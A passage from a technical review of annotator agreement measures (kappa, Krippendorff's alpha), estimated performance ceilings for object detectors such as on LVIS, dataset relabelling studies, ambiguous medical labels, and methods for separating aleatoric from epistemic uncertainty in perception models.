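κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. If half the people are pushing bicycles, pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64. If one in twenty is, each annotator says "yes" 14 per cent of the time, pₑ rises to 0.76 and kappa falls to 0.25. The annotators are equally accurate in both cases.

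Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Rare answers affect it in the same way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four text-labelling studies in which fewer than 14 per cent of the labels were positive. Annotators gave the same answer more than 85 per cent of the time, yet alpha was below 0.45.

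Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, treat an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and 0.667 as acceptable. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) argues against such universal cut-offs, because the values a statistic can reach depend on the number of annotators and on how common each label is. A reader told only that alpha was 0.45 can't tell whether the annotators were careless or the class was rare. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends also reporting confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreements.

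Both statistics also assume that the annotators are labelling the same object. In object detection, they first have to find the objects, and one person may draw three boxes where another draws four. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst use a version of alpha that pairs up the boxes before comparing their classes. It uses the pairing with the most overlap, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An unpaired box gets a filler class, which counts as a disagreement.

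The result depends on how much overlap the developer requires. Seen from the side, a person might be 0.6 m wide, and the person and bicycle together 1.8 m. If one annotator boxes only the person and another includes the bicycle, the boxes overlap by about a third. With a threshold of one half, the boxes don't match, and the comparison records two objects, each missed by one annotator, even though both annotators labelled the person as a pedestrian and disagreed only about whether the bicycle belongs in the box.

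### An estimated ceiling for LVIS

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst define label convergence as the highest score a detector could reach when the test labels contradict each other. They estimated a range for this limit on each of five datasets in which at least two people had labelled every image. Scores are mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Images | Annotators per image | Estimated range | Best detector in the study |
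|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVIS, everyday photographs | 5,000 | 2 | 62.64–67.52 | 66.8 |
| TexBiG, document pages | 2,257 | 2.16 on average | 80.28–83.50 | 49.84 |
| VinDr-CXR, chest X-rays | 15,000 | 3 | 44.12–50.05 | 31.4 |
| COCO with a second set of labels | 80,067 | 2 | 25.35–31.43, not used as a ceiling | none given |
| Open Images with a second set of labels | 4,773 | 2 | 17.33–23.75, not used as a ceiling | none given |

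The LVIS result is the most direct. The 5,000 images come from a subset that two people labelled under the same guidelines so the dataset's makers could check consistency. The subset covers 1,203 classes and about 100,000 objects. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treated one annotator's boxes as a detector's output and the other's as the truth, and swapped the roles at random. Calculating average precision normally involves ranking a detector's boxes by confidence. People don't give confidence scores, so the researchers assigned 0.99 to every box.

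They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random samples, each with a tenth of the images. The mean was 65.08, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 62.64 (62.63 in the abstract) to 67.52. The Co-DETR detector scored 66.8 on the same subset. They concluded that models already have enough capacity for current detection problems, and that researchers should work on clearer problem specifications and cleaner test labels.

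The interval is probably too wide. Scores on 500 images vary about three times as much as scores on 5,000, so if average precision behaves roughly like an ordinary mean, the interval for the whole subset would be about 64.3 to 65.9. Co-DETR would then already have exceeded the ceiling.

For TexBiG and the X-rays, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst calculated alpha and converted it with a line fitted to the other three datasets:

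average precision = 0.836α + 0.197

The line fits fairly well (R² = 0.85), but it gives perfectly consistent annotators a score of 103 out of 100. The X-ray analysis also used an overlap threshold of 0.4, although the line was fitted to thresholds from 0.5 upwards. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) gives a more general reason for caution. The same agreement score can correspond to very different limits on a ranking measure such as average precision, depending on whether annotators disagree mostly about important or unimportant cases.

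### Five kinds of disagreement

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also sorted the disagreements into five kinds. Two annotators may draw different boundaries around an object or assign it to different classes. One may miss an object, mark something that isn't there, or draw a single box where the other draws several. Class disagreements and missed objects were the most common, and both increased when the comparison required closer overlap.

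With only two sets of labels, nobody can tell a missed object from an invented one, so the analysis groups the two together. The results also depend on the order of comparison. The program first matches boxes of the same class, then tries merging boxes within a class, and only then looks for matching boxes of different classes. It counts any remaining boxes as missing or additional, which would include the two pedestrian boxes, with and without the bicycle.

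These categories describe what a disagreement looks like, not what caused it. In one LVIS photograph of a kitchen, one annotator boxed two cupboards separately and the other boxed them together. One included a drawer and the other left it out. One mistook a window for a cupboard, and one overlooked a cupboard. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst attribute the merged boxes to the guidelines, the window to image quality and the overlooked cupboard to a slip. For the drawer, they think either unclear guidelines or the annotator's skill could be responsible. They had to look at the photograph to make these judgements, and could not check them with the annotators.

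The LVIS subset doesn't record who labelled what, so a developer can't check whether leaving out the drawer was one person's convention or a slip.

### Whether agreement caps a model's score

The idea that annotator agreement limits a model's performance is older than label convergence. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of phrase labelling in text, measured how well individual annotators matched a reference standard and described the result as effectively an upper bound on the performance of systems trained on their labels. Richie and colleagues found the same claim in many papers and university lectures, usually about agreement between annotators.

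Agreement between two annotators does not cap a model's agreement with either of them. If each annotator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82 per cent of cases. A perfect model agrees with each of them on 90 per cent. If a model is right with probability q and its errors are independent of theirs, the probability that it agrees with a given annotator is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). This exceeds 82 per cent whenever q exceeds 90 per cent, so any such model that is more accurate than the annotators agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

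Majority voting raises the limit on measured accuracy in this example but does not remove it. A perfect model scores 90 per cent against one annotator's labels because the other 10 per cent are mistakes. Against the majority vote of three such annotators, it would score 97.2 per cent.

Richie and colleagues tested the claim in simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled the same 100 test cases, with equal probability of answering "yes" on any given case. Each also labelled half of the 1,000 training cases. Averaged over 100 runs, kappa was about 0.35 between the trained model and the annotators, but 0.16 between the annotators themselves. Because the annotators were statistically identical, the result also applies to one person giving both sets of labels, so self-agreement isn't a cap on model performance either.

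The model also outperformed annotator agreement in many simulations where the annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes". It fell behind when they relied heavily on information it didn't have. An annotator who can step through a video has this advantage over a detector that receives one frame. Low agreement tended to go with low model scores, which may be why the claim has lasted. But Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, across six papers, that outperformed annotator agreement.

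Average precision also lets a detector score higher than a human annotator without finding or placing any object better, because it rewards giving correct boxes higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose one annotator draws 100 boxes and 80 of them match the other annotator's 100. If every box is given a confidence of 0.99, their order is arbitrary, precision stays near 0.8 and average precision is about 0.64. A detector could output the same boxes but give the 80 matching ones higher confidence. Its precision would then be 1 until it had found 80 per cent of the objects, and its average precision would be 0.80.

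Detectors have now passed the LVIS figure. *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training* (Zong, Song and Liu, 2023), which introduced Co-DETR, reports 67.9 on the full LVIS validation set. Co-DETR still leads Papers With Code 2's *2D Object Detection on LVIS v1.0 val*, a community leaderboard built on an archive, with a score of 68. The next entry scores 63.5. The same site lists Co-DETR at 72 on minival, a smaller validation set. The choice of images alone can therefore move one detector's score by four points, nearly the width of the estimated range. *TAPe+ML v3.5* (2026) reports 82.5 on the two validation sets combined, which is not a standard test set.

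General-purpose models can also do the task. According to *GroundAnything* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reaches an F1 score of 72.58 on LVIS when boxes must overlap by half, and 24.02 when they must overlap by 95 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall without using confidence scores, so these figures can't be compared with the ceiling.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst anticipated that a model could exceed their ceiling if most of the labels follow one convention. The model can learn that convention and agree with the majority more often than annotators agree with each other. Neither a high score nor high agreement between annotators would then show that the model's developers wanted that convention.

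*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives conditions under which a model's accuracy against combined human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, but no such bound can hold when the model has learned the annotators' shared mistakes.

### Relabelling existing datasets

The second set of COCO labels in the table came from Ma, Ushiku and Sagara, who in 2022 relabelled five classes in COCO and Open Images under their own guidelines. This experiment appears to isolate an unclear concept. The old and new COCO labels match at only about 28, compared with 65 for LVIS, where both annotators followed the same guidelines.

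But the annotators and their process changed along with the guidelines, and the classes and images differ from those in LVIS. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst found further problems, including annotation files that didn't correspond to any image. Some boxes matched exactly, which suggests that somebody had copied them from the original. They therefore refused to calculate a ceiling from these sets, though they used them to fit the line for the X-rays. Measuring the effect of the guidelines would require assigning annotators at random to the old or new ones and giving both groups the same images and tools.

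A larger relabelling project shows how a convention can look like a mistake. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled images from COCO, Pascal VOC and the driving datasets Cityscapes and KITTI. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, in three rounds. They could see the earlier points, so they could add what others had missed. Other annotators drew the boxes, and then at least 11 people chose a class for each box.

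For KITTI this produced 60 per cent more objects than the original labels. The original annotators had deliberately left objects unlabelled in areas they marked as "don't care" regions, and many of the new boxes are small or doubtful. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80 per cent support, missing boxes fell from 57.4 to 2.4 per cent of the original number in KITTI, and from 44.1 to 7.3 per cent in COCO. The apparent number of faults in the old labels therefore depends heavily on which objects the developer thinks they should have included.

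Wrong classes were rare in all four datasets, from 0.1 per cent of the original boxes in Cityscapes to 2.6 per cent in KITTI, but they were among the most common disagreements in LVIS. One likely reason is that LVIS has 1,203 classes, while the other four datasets have between 7 and 80.

The annotators in the new study also saw a suggested class for each box, and people who are unsure tend to accept a suggestion. Penquitt and colleagues measured this effect by collecting some answers without suggestions. The suggestions inflated support for the suggested class in Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but hardly at all in KITTI. Because only the suggestion changed, this comparison isolates one cause of agreement. Agreement among eleven people is much weaker evidence when it comes from the same suggestion than when they decide independently.

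Annotators could also answer "can't solve" if an object was ambiguous or unrecognisable. This is better than forcing them to guess, but it combines uncertainty about the labelling rule with uncertainty about what the image shows. An annotator who clearly sees a person pushing a bicycle but doesn't know the rule for labelling them would give the same answer as one who sees only a dark smudge.

Correcting labels can change which models look best. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) describes a cleaned set of COCO masks, the outlines that annotators draw around objects. Among fifty detectors, those with visibly sharper masks scored higher on the new set, so errors in the old labels had been lowering the scores of accurate masks. Penquitt and colleagues compared boxes instead and found that scores changed but the ranking of models stayed much the same.

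Earlier work used repeated labels for whole images. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H by collecting many people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image, and found that training on the spread of answers made classifiers more robust. Several groups relabelled ImageNet around the same time, partly because one label is not enough for a photograph of several objects. However, when annotators give a single answer per image, they can't overlook a box or merge two.

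### Ambiguous cases and unreliable readers in medicine

Dermatology has the same difficulty, since a photograph of a rash may not be enough for a diagnosis, and the dermatologist may also be mistaken. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) tried to separate annotation uncertainty, which comes from unreliable labels, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from the limited information in the case.

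The dermatologists gave lists of possible conditions instead of single answers. For each case, Stutz and colleagues used the lists to estimate which sets of probabilities for the conditions were plausible. They drew many of these sets, scored the AI system against each and averaged the results. They found that the usual method, which reduces each case's lists to one label, makes the system look better than it is.

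A simplified example shows how this separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose each dermatologist has to choose between eczema and psoriasis. If two dermatologists disagree, the best estimate is that half of all dermatologists would say eczema, but the true share could be almost anything. With a flat prior, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.22. If a hundred dermatologists split evenly, the estimate is still one half, but the standard deviation falls to 0.05. The additional labels remove most of the annotation uncertainty, but the case is still ambiguous.

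As with the pushed bicycles, though, the split can have more than one cause. The photograph may lack the necessary detail, or two schools of dermatology may use different names for the same rash. A model of this kind would treat both as inherent uncertainty. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating all such variation as noise, because that assumes there is one true answer.

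A more informative test could show whether readers disagree because the photograph is poor or because they use names differently, but medical tests are not always decisive. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that even examining tissue under a microscope, the usual gold standard in dermatology, produces only moderate agreement. In endometriosis, ultrasound, MRI, surgery and tissue samples often lead to different conclusions, according to *The problem with the 'truth'*. If a reader changes their mind after seeing the MRI, the ultrasound image probably lacked some relevant information. If two readers still disagree after seeing every scan, the quality of a single scan is a less likely explanation.

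Dropping the difficult cases is easier, but it hides the problem. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists judged whether tissue samples showed a type of skin cancer. The researchers excluded cases with a three-to-three split from the accuracy figure for each class because the truth remained unclear. That is defensible for measuring errors, but a hospital will still receive such cases, and the accuracy figure doesn't cover them.

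### Phrases with more than one reading

In open-vocabulary segmentation, a user types a phrase such as "striped cat" and the model outlines every object that fits. Because there is no fixed list of classes, annotators have no full set of definitions to follow. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's model for this task and gives several reasons why people interpret phrases differently. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, "large" is a matter of opinion, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. Objects can also be blurred or partly hidden, which is a problem with the image rather than the phrase.

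Carion and colleagues had three annotators work independently on image–phrase pairs in the SA-Co/Gold test set to allow for different readings. Their main score multiplies a measure of how well the outlines match by a measure of agreement on whether the object is present. The score was 55.5 for two annotators chosen at random and 76.2 for the two who agreed best on each phrase and image. They take the gap as a sign that the task is inherently ambiguous.

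But slips would also produce a gap. For the yes-or-no question of whether an object is present, three answers always include two that match. Annotators who shared one clear rule and slipped independently 10 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of random comparisons and every best-pair comparison. This probably explains why the presence measure rose from 0.87 to 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. The counting argument alone can't explain why the outline measure rose from 63.4 to 77.0, but careless outlines and different ideas about the mirror's frame could both contribute.

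Across all of SA-Co/Gold, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored an estimated 72.8. Both figures use the best match among the three sets of labels, so comparing SAM 3's 54.1 with the 55.5 for random pairs would not show that the model had reached human level.

Scoring a model against the annotation it matches best is sensible if all three annotators' readings are acceptable. In that case, a model that leaves out the mirror's frame shouldn't lose points when one of the annotators did the same. But if two annotators include the frame and the third forgets it, the model gets the same credit for matching a mistake. The scoring rule can't distinguish these cases without information about why the third annotator left the frame out.

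SAM 3 users can make their request more specific by adding a box around an example. On LVIS, one example raised the score from 54.7 to 78.4 in a test limited to images that contained the object. Some of that gain may come from the example itself, since it was one of the objects to be found. Carion and colleagues note that an example can be ambiguous on its own, because a box around a dog could mean all dogs or only dogs of that breed.

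### Which designs separate the causes

How much repeated labelling reveals depends on what the developer keeps the same.

| What changes between labels | What the comparison can isolate | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the annotator | Nothing beyond differences between people | Unclear concepts, slips and unreadable images |
| Only the number of annotators | Doubt due to having too few answers | Unclear concepts and unreadable images |
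| Only the occasion, with the same annotator | Slips, if the image is clear and the person has forgotten their answer | Slips and guesses, if the image is dark |
| Only the instructions | An unclear concept, if the image is clear | Clearer concepts and new rules for guessing, if the image is dark |
| Only the image, for example by adding a later frame or a laser scan | An unreadable image | Missing detail and a concept that depends on that detail |

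The LVIS subset and the three sets of labels in SA-Co/Gold belong in the first row, and Stutz and colleagues' approach is closest to the second. Few researchers have used the third. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring people's agreement with themselves as well as with each other, but finds that language researchers very rarely report self-agreement.

A developer can combine several rows in one experiment. Suppose annotators label people with bicycles in bright and dark images, and half of the annotators, chosen at random, get a new rule that anyone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. In this invented example, pairs of annotators using the old rule disagree on 30 per cent of the bright images and 45 per cent of the dark ones, while pairs using the new rule disagree on 6 and 21 per cent. The new rule reduces disagreement by 24 percentage points in both kinds of image, and darkness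 increases it by 15 points under either rule. Having annotators relabel some of the bright images a few weeks later would show how much of the remaining 6 per cent comes from slips.

If the new rule also required annotators to choose "pedestrian" whenever they were unsure, disagreement on the dark images might fall to 10 per cent. The labels would be more consistent, but the annotators still could not see whether the person's feet were on the ground.

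## Controlled tests of run-time uncertainty estimates

On the road, a vehicle's planning software has to rely on what the perception model computes, because no one can ask annotators about an image the vehicle has just recorded. Some models compute two uncertainty estimates alongside the class probabilities, one aleatoric and one epistemic. These estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the correct values for an ordinary photograph. Researchers have instead tested them by creating synthetic data for which the correct values are known, by corrupting labels in a controlled way, and by comparing the estimates with disagreement among several experts.

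### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The two figures often come from an ensemble, a group of networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on inputs where the data settle the answer, and to differ where the data leave it open. The entropy formula given earlier for repeated runs of one network applies here too. If M members give class probabilities p₁ to p_M with average p̄, it becomes

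H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ D(pₘ ‖ p̄)

H is entropy, as before, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of pₘ log₂(pₘ/p̄). D is zero when a member's prediction matches the average and grows as the two diverge. The first term on the right is the aleatoric figure, and the second, which measures the members' disagreement, is the epistemic figure.

Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, with the rest on "cyclist". Their entropies are 0.47 bits and 1 bit, so the aleatoric figure, which is the average, is 0.73 bits. The average prediction is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the epistemic figure is the difference of 0.15 bits. The aleatoric figure is therefore five sixths of the total, even though one member is nearly certain and the other is undecided.

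For a quantity such as distance, each ensemble member gives an estimate and a noise variance. The aleatoric figure is the average of the noise variances, and the epistemic figure is the variance of the estimates. If two members estimate a person's distance as 12 m and 14 m, with noise variances of 3 m² and 5 m², the ensemble's estimate is 13 m, with an aleatoric figure of 4 m² and an epistemic figure of 1 m².

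Both calculations use only the ensemble's outputs. An error that all the members share, for instance because the networks are all too small, does not increase their disagreement.

### Seventeen methods against known answers

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, include this shared error in what an uncertainty estimate should capture. Posterior risk is the expected loss of a model's prediction, averaged over every true relation between input and answer that is still plausible given the training data. For squared error it has three terms:

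posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible true averages + (prediction − mean of the plausible true averages)²

The noise variance, also called the Bayes error, is the aleatoric part. The next term is the spread of plausible truths, which shrinks with more data. Wizgall and colleagues call the last term the deployment gap. It measures how far the model's prediction is from the best prediction the same data would support, and it can come from wrong assumptions, an overly simple model or poor training.

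Suppose the ensemble's figures of 4 and 1 m² are exactly right, but the best estimate from its training data would have been 11 m instead of 13 m. The gap adds 2² = 4 m², so the posterior risk is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 m². A method that includes only the first two terms gives 5 m², so the developer would expect a typical error of 2.2 m when it is really 3 m.

Averaging over the plausible truths prevents an estimate that is right by luck from appearing certain. Under a simpler standard that compared the prediction with the one true answer, the ensemble would appear to have no epistemic uncertainty if the true average happened to be 13 m, even though nobody could have known from its training data that the estimate was right.

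Wizgall and colleagues built synthetic tasks because real data don't come with a known distribution of plausible functions. They kept the inputs from 13 public tables, on subjects such as concrete, abalone and white wine, and replaced the answers with values from a function drawn at random from a known family, plus noise of known size. Combining the same family with the training sample gives the correct distribution of plausible functions. The three families were Gaussian processes, which make the answers at similar inputs related; sums of decision trees, which produce steps; and small neural networks. Combining the tables and families with four noise patterns and two patterns of data coverage gave 312 conditions, each with ten repeats.

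Rank correlation measured how closely the figures from 17 methods followed the order of the true values. It is 1 when the two orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. Figures that were 4 too low for every input would not lower the score, because the order would stay the same. A shortfall that varied between inputs could lower it by changing the order.

The methods' estimates had correlations of 0.42 to 0.86 with the true aleatoric values and 0.16 to 0.69 with the true epistemic values. VLGP and SNGP-Het, which both use Gaussian processes, performed best on the two combined. Two neural-network methods, NN-DEUP and NN-EDL, ranked lowest for epistemic uncertainty whichever family had produced the answers. In the detailed results, every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible truths more closely than the spread and the gap combined, though the abstract says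 this of most methods. So the methods mostly estimate how much uncertainty the data leave about the answer, and largely leave out the model's bias.

NN-EDL shows how a network can fit the data well and still divide the uncertainty arbitrarily. The network outputs a total variance and a ratio for splitting it into noise and epistemic uncertainty, but the labels constrain only the total. Splitting a variance of 6 into 3 and 3 implies exactly the same distribution of answers as splitting it into 5 and 1. A penalty in the usual training objective favours a larger epistemic share where the noise is greater, so the epistemic estimate partly reflects noise.

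The failure of NN-DEUP is more surprising, because its epistemic estimate comes from a second network that learns to predict the first one's squared errors on held-out examples, and those errors include the bias. But they also include the noise, and with only one answer per input the method cannot estimate how the noise varies. It subtracts the same average noise level everywhere, so inputs with above-average noise look epistemically uncertain, which is probably one reason for its low score. Uncertainty wrappers, which estimate error rates for different operating situations, also learn from labelled errors, but they don't need to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise.

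### When the two figures rise together

Some correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates is to be expected, because noisy answers carry less information and leave the true relation more uncertain. In tests with known answers, Wizgall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the true noise variance and the true spread of plausible functions. Researchers usually treat correlated estimates as a fault and call them entangled, and an earlier benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) used the correlation as one criterion.

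An ordinary ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below that standard. NGBoost-NIG, a tree-based method that splits a total variance much as NN-EDL does, had a correlation of 1.00. Its epistemic and aleatoric estimates put the inputs in the same order, so the epistemic estimate gave a developer no extra information for ranking them.

Another common check is whether the epistemic figure is high on unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and measured how well the epistemic figure picked out red ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. VLGP scored 0.979, and a simple measure of distance from the training data scored 0.982. When they chose red and white wines at matching distances, VLGP fell to 0.534 and the ensemble scored highest, at 0.666. The matched wines still differed enough for a classifier trained on both colours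 to score 0.954. A person pushing a bicycle at dusk may be a similar case, because everything in the image is familiar and only the combination is rare.

The benchmark is weak evidence about which method to use in a vehicle. Each input has between 4 and 21 numbers, the training sets have fewer than 5,000 examples, and every task is to predict a quantity. A camera image contains far more numbers, and a detector has to find objects and classify them as well as estimate their positions. The finding about bias probably applies to perception better than the ranking of methods does, because it follows from what the methods compute.

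One comparison does bear on cameras, because a network that condenses an image into a few features may give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, and later calculations cannot then distinguish them. SNGP-Het limits this by making the network roughly preserve distances between inputs. Its epistemic correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for a method that also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but lacks this constraint, though the two methods also build the final layer differently. When Wizgall and colleagues added only the constraint to four other networks, the networks' correlations rose by about 0.10.

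### Outlines drawn by several doctors

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, tested models that outline objects pixel by pixel, using lung scans with nodules, head and neck scans with tumours, and photographs of the retina. Four or five specialists had outlined each image. The researchers combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five options for epistemic uncertainty, including leaving it out, and trained the 19 combinations that were possible.

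Since nobody knows the true values for such images, they gave each figure a job. The epistemic figure should pick out images that they had blurred or otherwise altered, or that came from a different camera. The aleatoric figure should be high at pixels where the specialists disagreed, and the total should match how often the model was wrong. They then checked whether the figure meant for the job did better than a rival figure, using the score

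Δ = (arctan(U_c/U_i) − π/4) / (π/4)

where U_c is the performance of the intended figure and U_i that of the rival. (The sign flips for measures on which lower is better.) Equal performance gives zero. Results of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.41, but so do 0.06 and 0.03, so a good score doesn't mean that either figure is useful. Christensen and colleagues add that Δ does not directly measure how far the two figures depend on each other.

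For most models and tasks, the uncertainty estimate intended for the task performed better than the other one. Ensembles of five networks did best overall, and an ensemble of ordinary networks had an average rank of 1.6 out of 19 on the tumour scans. Among the methods that need less computation, though, success at detecting altered images depended partly on how the model handled aleatoric uncertainty, which should have made no difference if the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were separate.

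In every model that had an epistemic component, the epistemic figure averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, so the total was little more than the aleatoric figure. Christensen and colleagues call this epistemic collapse. The entropy formula may be partly responsible. In the two-member example, predictions as far apart as 0.9 and 0.5 gave an epistemic-to-aleatoric ratio of only 0.2. Multiplying the epistemic figure by a constant before adding it did not help.

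The method of summarising uncertainty over a whole image also mattered. Model uncertainty is highest at the borders of objects, and large objects have long borders, so an average over the image can make every large nodule look unfamiliar. Dividing by border length gave the best results on the lung scans. A driving system would have the same problem with a nearby pedestrian, whose outline is much longer than a distant pedestrian's.

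The aleatoric test is based on the specialists' disagreement, and in the lung scans they mostly disagreed about whether there was a nodule. For some images, three of the four outlines are empty. As with the dermatologists' split, the cause may be an unclear image or an unclear definition of the concept, and a model that reproduces the disagreement scores the same in either case.

### Spoiling labels on purpose

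In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the training labels at random in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and in CIFAR-10, but left the test images unchanged. They then divided the percentage change in the average epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the average aleatoric estimate. They interpret a ratio of zero to mean that the added noise does not affect the epistemic estimate, and a ratio of one to mean that the two estimates are fully entangled.

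The results below are for the entropy formula, ignoring sign. In two of the experiments, Toure and Stephens trained a whole network to represent uncertainty about its own weights. In the other, they froze a pretrained network and trained only a new final part in this way.

| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, whole network | CIFAR-10, whole network | CIFAR-10, frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 |
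| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.344 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.832 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 |

With the frozen network and 10 per cent noise, a 10 per cent change in the aleatoric figure went with an 18 per cent change in the epistemic one. Toure and Stephens also tested their own epistemic estimate, which divides the variance of the members' probabilities for each class by twice their mean, then adds up the results. Its responses were similar, between 0.002 and 0.047 for whole networks and between 0.760 and 1.970 for the frozen one.

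They conclude that the training method caused the difference. But the network also changed, from a small one built for the task to a much larger one pretrained on other images, so the experiment doesn't show that freezing caused the whole effect. Many developers start from a pretrained network, so the large responses are a concern whatever their exact cause.

The right response is also probably not zero. Suppose someone estimates a distance by averaging a hundred readings, each with a noise variance of 4 m². The variance of the average is 0.04 m². If the noise variance doubles to 8 m², the variance of the average doubles to 0.08 m², so the response is exactly one even though the method has no fault. Noisy labels likewise carry less information about the true relation, so an epistemic estimate that hardly changes when half the labels are random may be too insensitive. The correlation of 0.42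 between the true values in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark also suggests that the response should not be zero.

The rise in the aleatoric figure matters more for separating the three stages. Toure and Stephens added all the noise during labelling and none to the test images. If half the labels in a ten-class dataset are drawn at random, a sneaker gets its correct label 55 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would give 2.4 bits of aleatoric uncertainty for a flawless photograph of a sneaker, out of a possible 3.3. A developer might mistake this for ambiguity in the image and buy a better camera, even though relabelling the training data would remove all of it.

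Splitting the epistemic figure by class can also show whether the members disagree about something dangerous, which a single number cannot. In a test on photographs of diabetic eye disease, Toure and Stephens had a model refer the most uncertain 20 per cent of cases to a doctor. When they ranked cases by the overall figure, the model misjudged as safe 34 per cent of the serious cases it kept. Ranking by the contributions of the serious classes reduced this to 30 per cent. A car maker could likewise rank scenes by the contribution of the "pedestrian" class alone.

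### A separate target for each figure

The methods described so far derive both uncertainty estimates from the same predicted probabilities. A prediction of 50 per cent "pedestrian" can come from a model that has learned that annotators split evenly on such images, or from one that has learned nothing about them. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal result that no calculation on the predicted probabilities alone can distinguish these cases. It also reports that the two estimates had a correlation of at least 0.78 for the nineteen methods in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark.

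The proposed remedy, structural separation, gives the model two extra outputs and trains each on its own target. The aleatoric output learns to predict the entropy of the annotators' answers. If three of five annotators answer "positive" and two answer "unknown", its target is 0.97 bits. The epistemic output learns to predict how far the model's answer is from the reference label. The two outputs share no trainable weights, so training one does not alter the other.

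On five datasets, the correlation between the two outputs was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods such as ensembles. The low correlation is partly due to a penalty on correlation during training. Without the penalty, the correlation on restaurant reviews was between 0.12 and 0.23, still far below that of the standard methods. It is again uncertain whether a correlation close to zero is correct. If the true quantities are related, a penalty can make the outputs less correlated than they should be.

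A better test is whether each output predicts what it is supposed to. On the three datasets with several annotators per text, the aleatoric output's correlation with annotator entropy was 0.68 to 0.74, while ensembles reached 0.28 to 0.41. This gain is large, but the output had been trained on annotator entropy and the ensembles had not. The epistemic output showed a smaller gain, with a correlation with actual errors of 0.33 to 0.38 across all five datasets, against 0.26 to 0.31 for ensembles. Mukherjee and colleagues also argue that their epistemic signal shrinks as data increase, but they measured the size of the training updates, which fell from 0.687 to 0.646, rather than the uncertainty estimate itself.

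A related model, CREDENCE, shows how much the aleatoric estimate depends on annotator data. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained its aleatoric output on annotator disagreement but took the epistemic estimate from disagreement among five prediction heads. On the restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate's correlation with the annotators' uncertainty was 0.785. It fell to 0.356 when they removed the aleatoric output, and to 0.523 when they kept it but trained it without annotator data. The epistemic estimate's correlation with errors stayed at about 0.28 throughout. Using fifteen heads instead of three raised the epistemic correlation from 0.189 to 0.312 and left the aleatoric one almost unchanged.

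This test measured the annotators' uncertainty as the share of "unknown" answers, which is not quite the same as disagreement. If a review never mentions the noise level, every annotator may answer "unknown", in which case they agree completely.

| Approach | Aleatoric figure | Epistemic figure | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Members' average entropy | Members' disagreement | One label per example |
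| NN-DEUP | Average error on held-out examples | Predicted error minus that average | One label per example, with some examples held out |
| CREDENCE | Output trained on annotator disagreement | Disagreement among prediction heads | Several annotators per example for the aleatoric output |
| Structural separation | Output trained on annotator entropy | Output trained on prediction error | Several annotators per example and a reference label |

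CREDENCE and the structural-separation model also need labels for intermediate concepts, such as whether a reviewer liked the food. Both studies used only text. Applying the method to street scenes would require several sets of bounding boxes for each image and a rule for matching them. No one has yet shown that the correlations would stay low in that setting.

### Choosing a repair from the two figures

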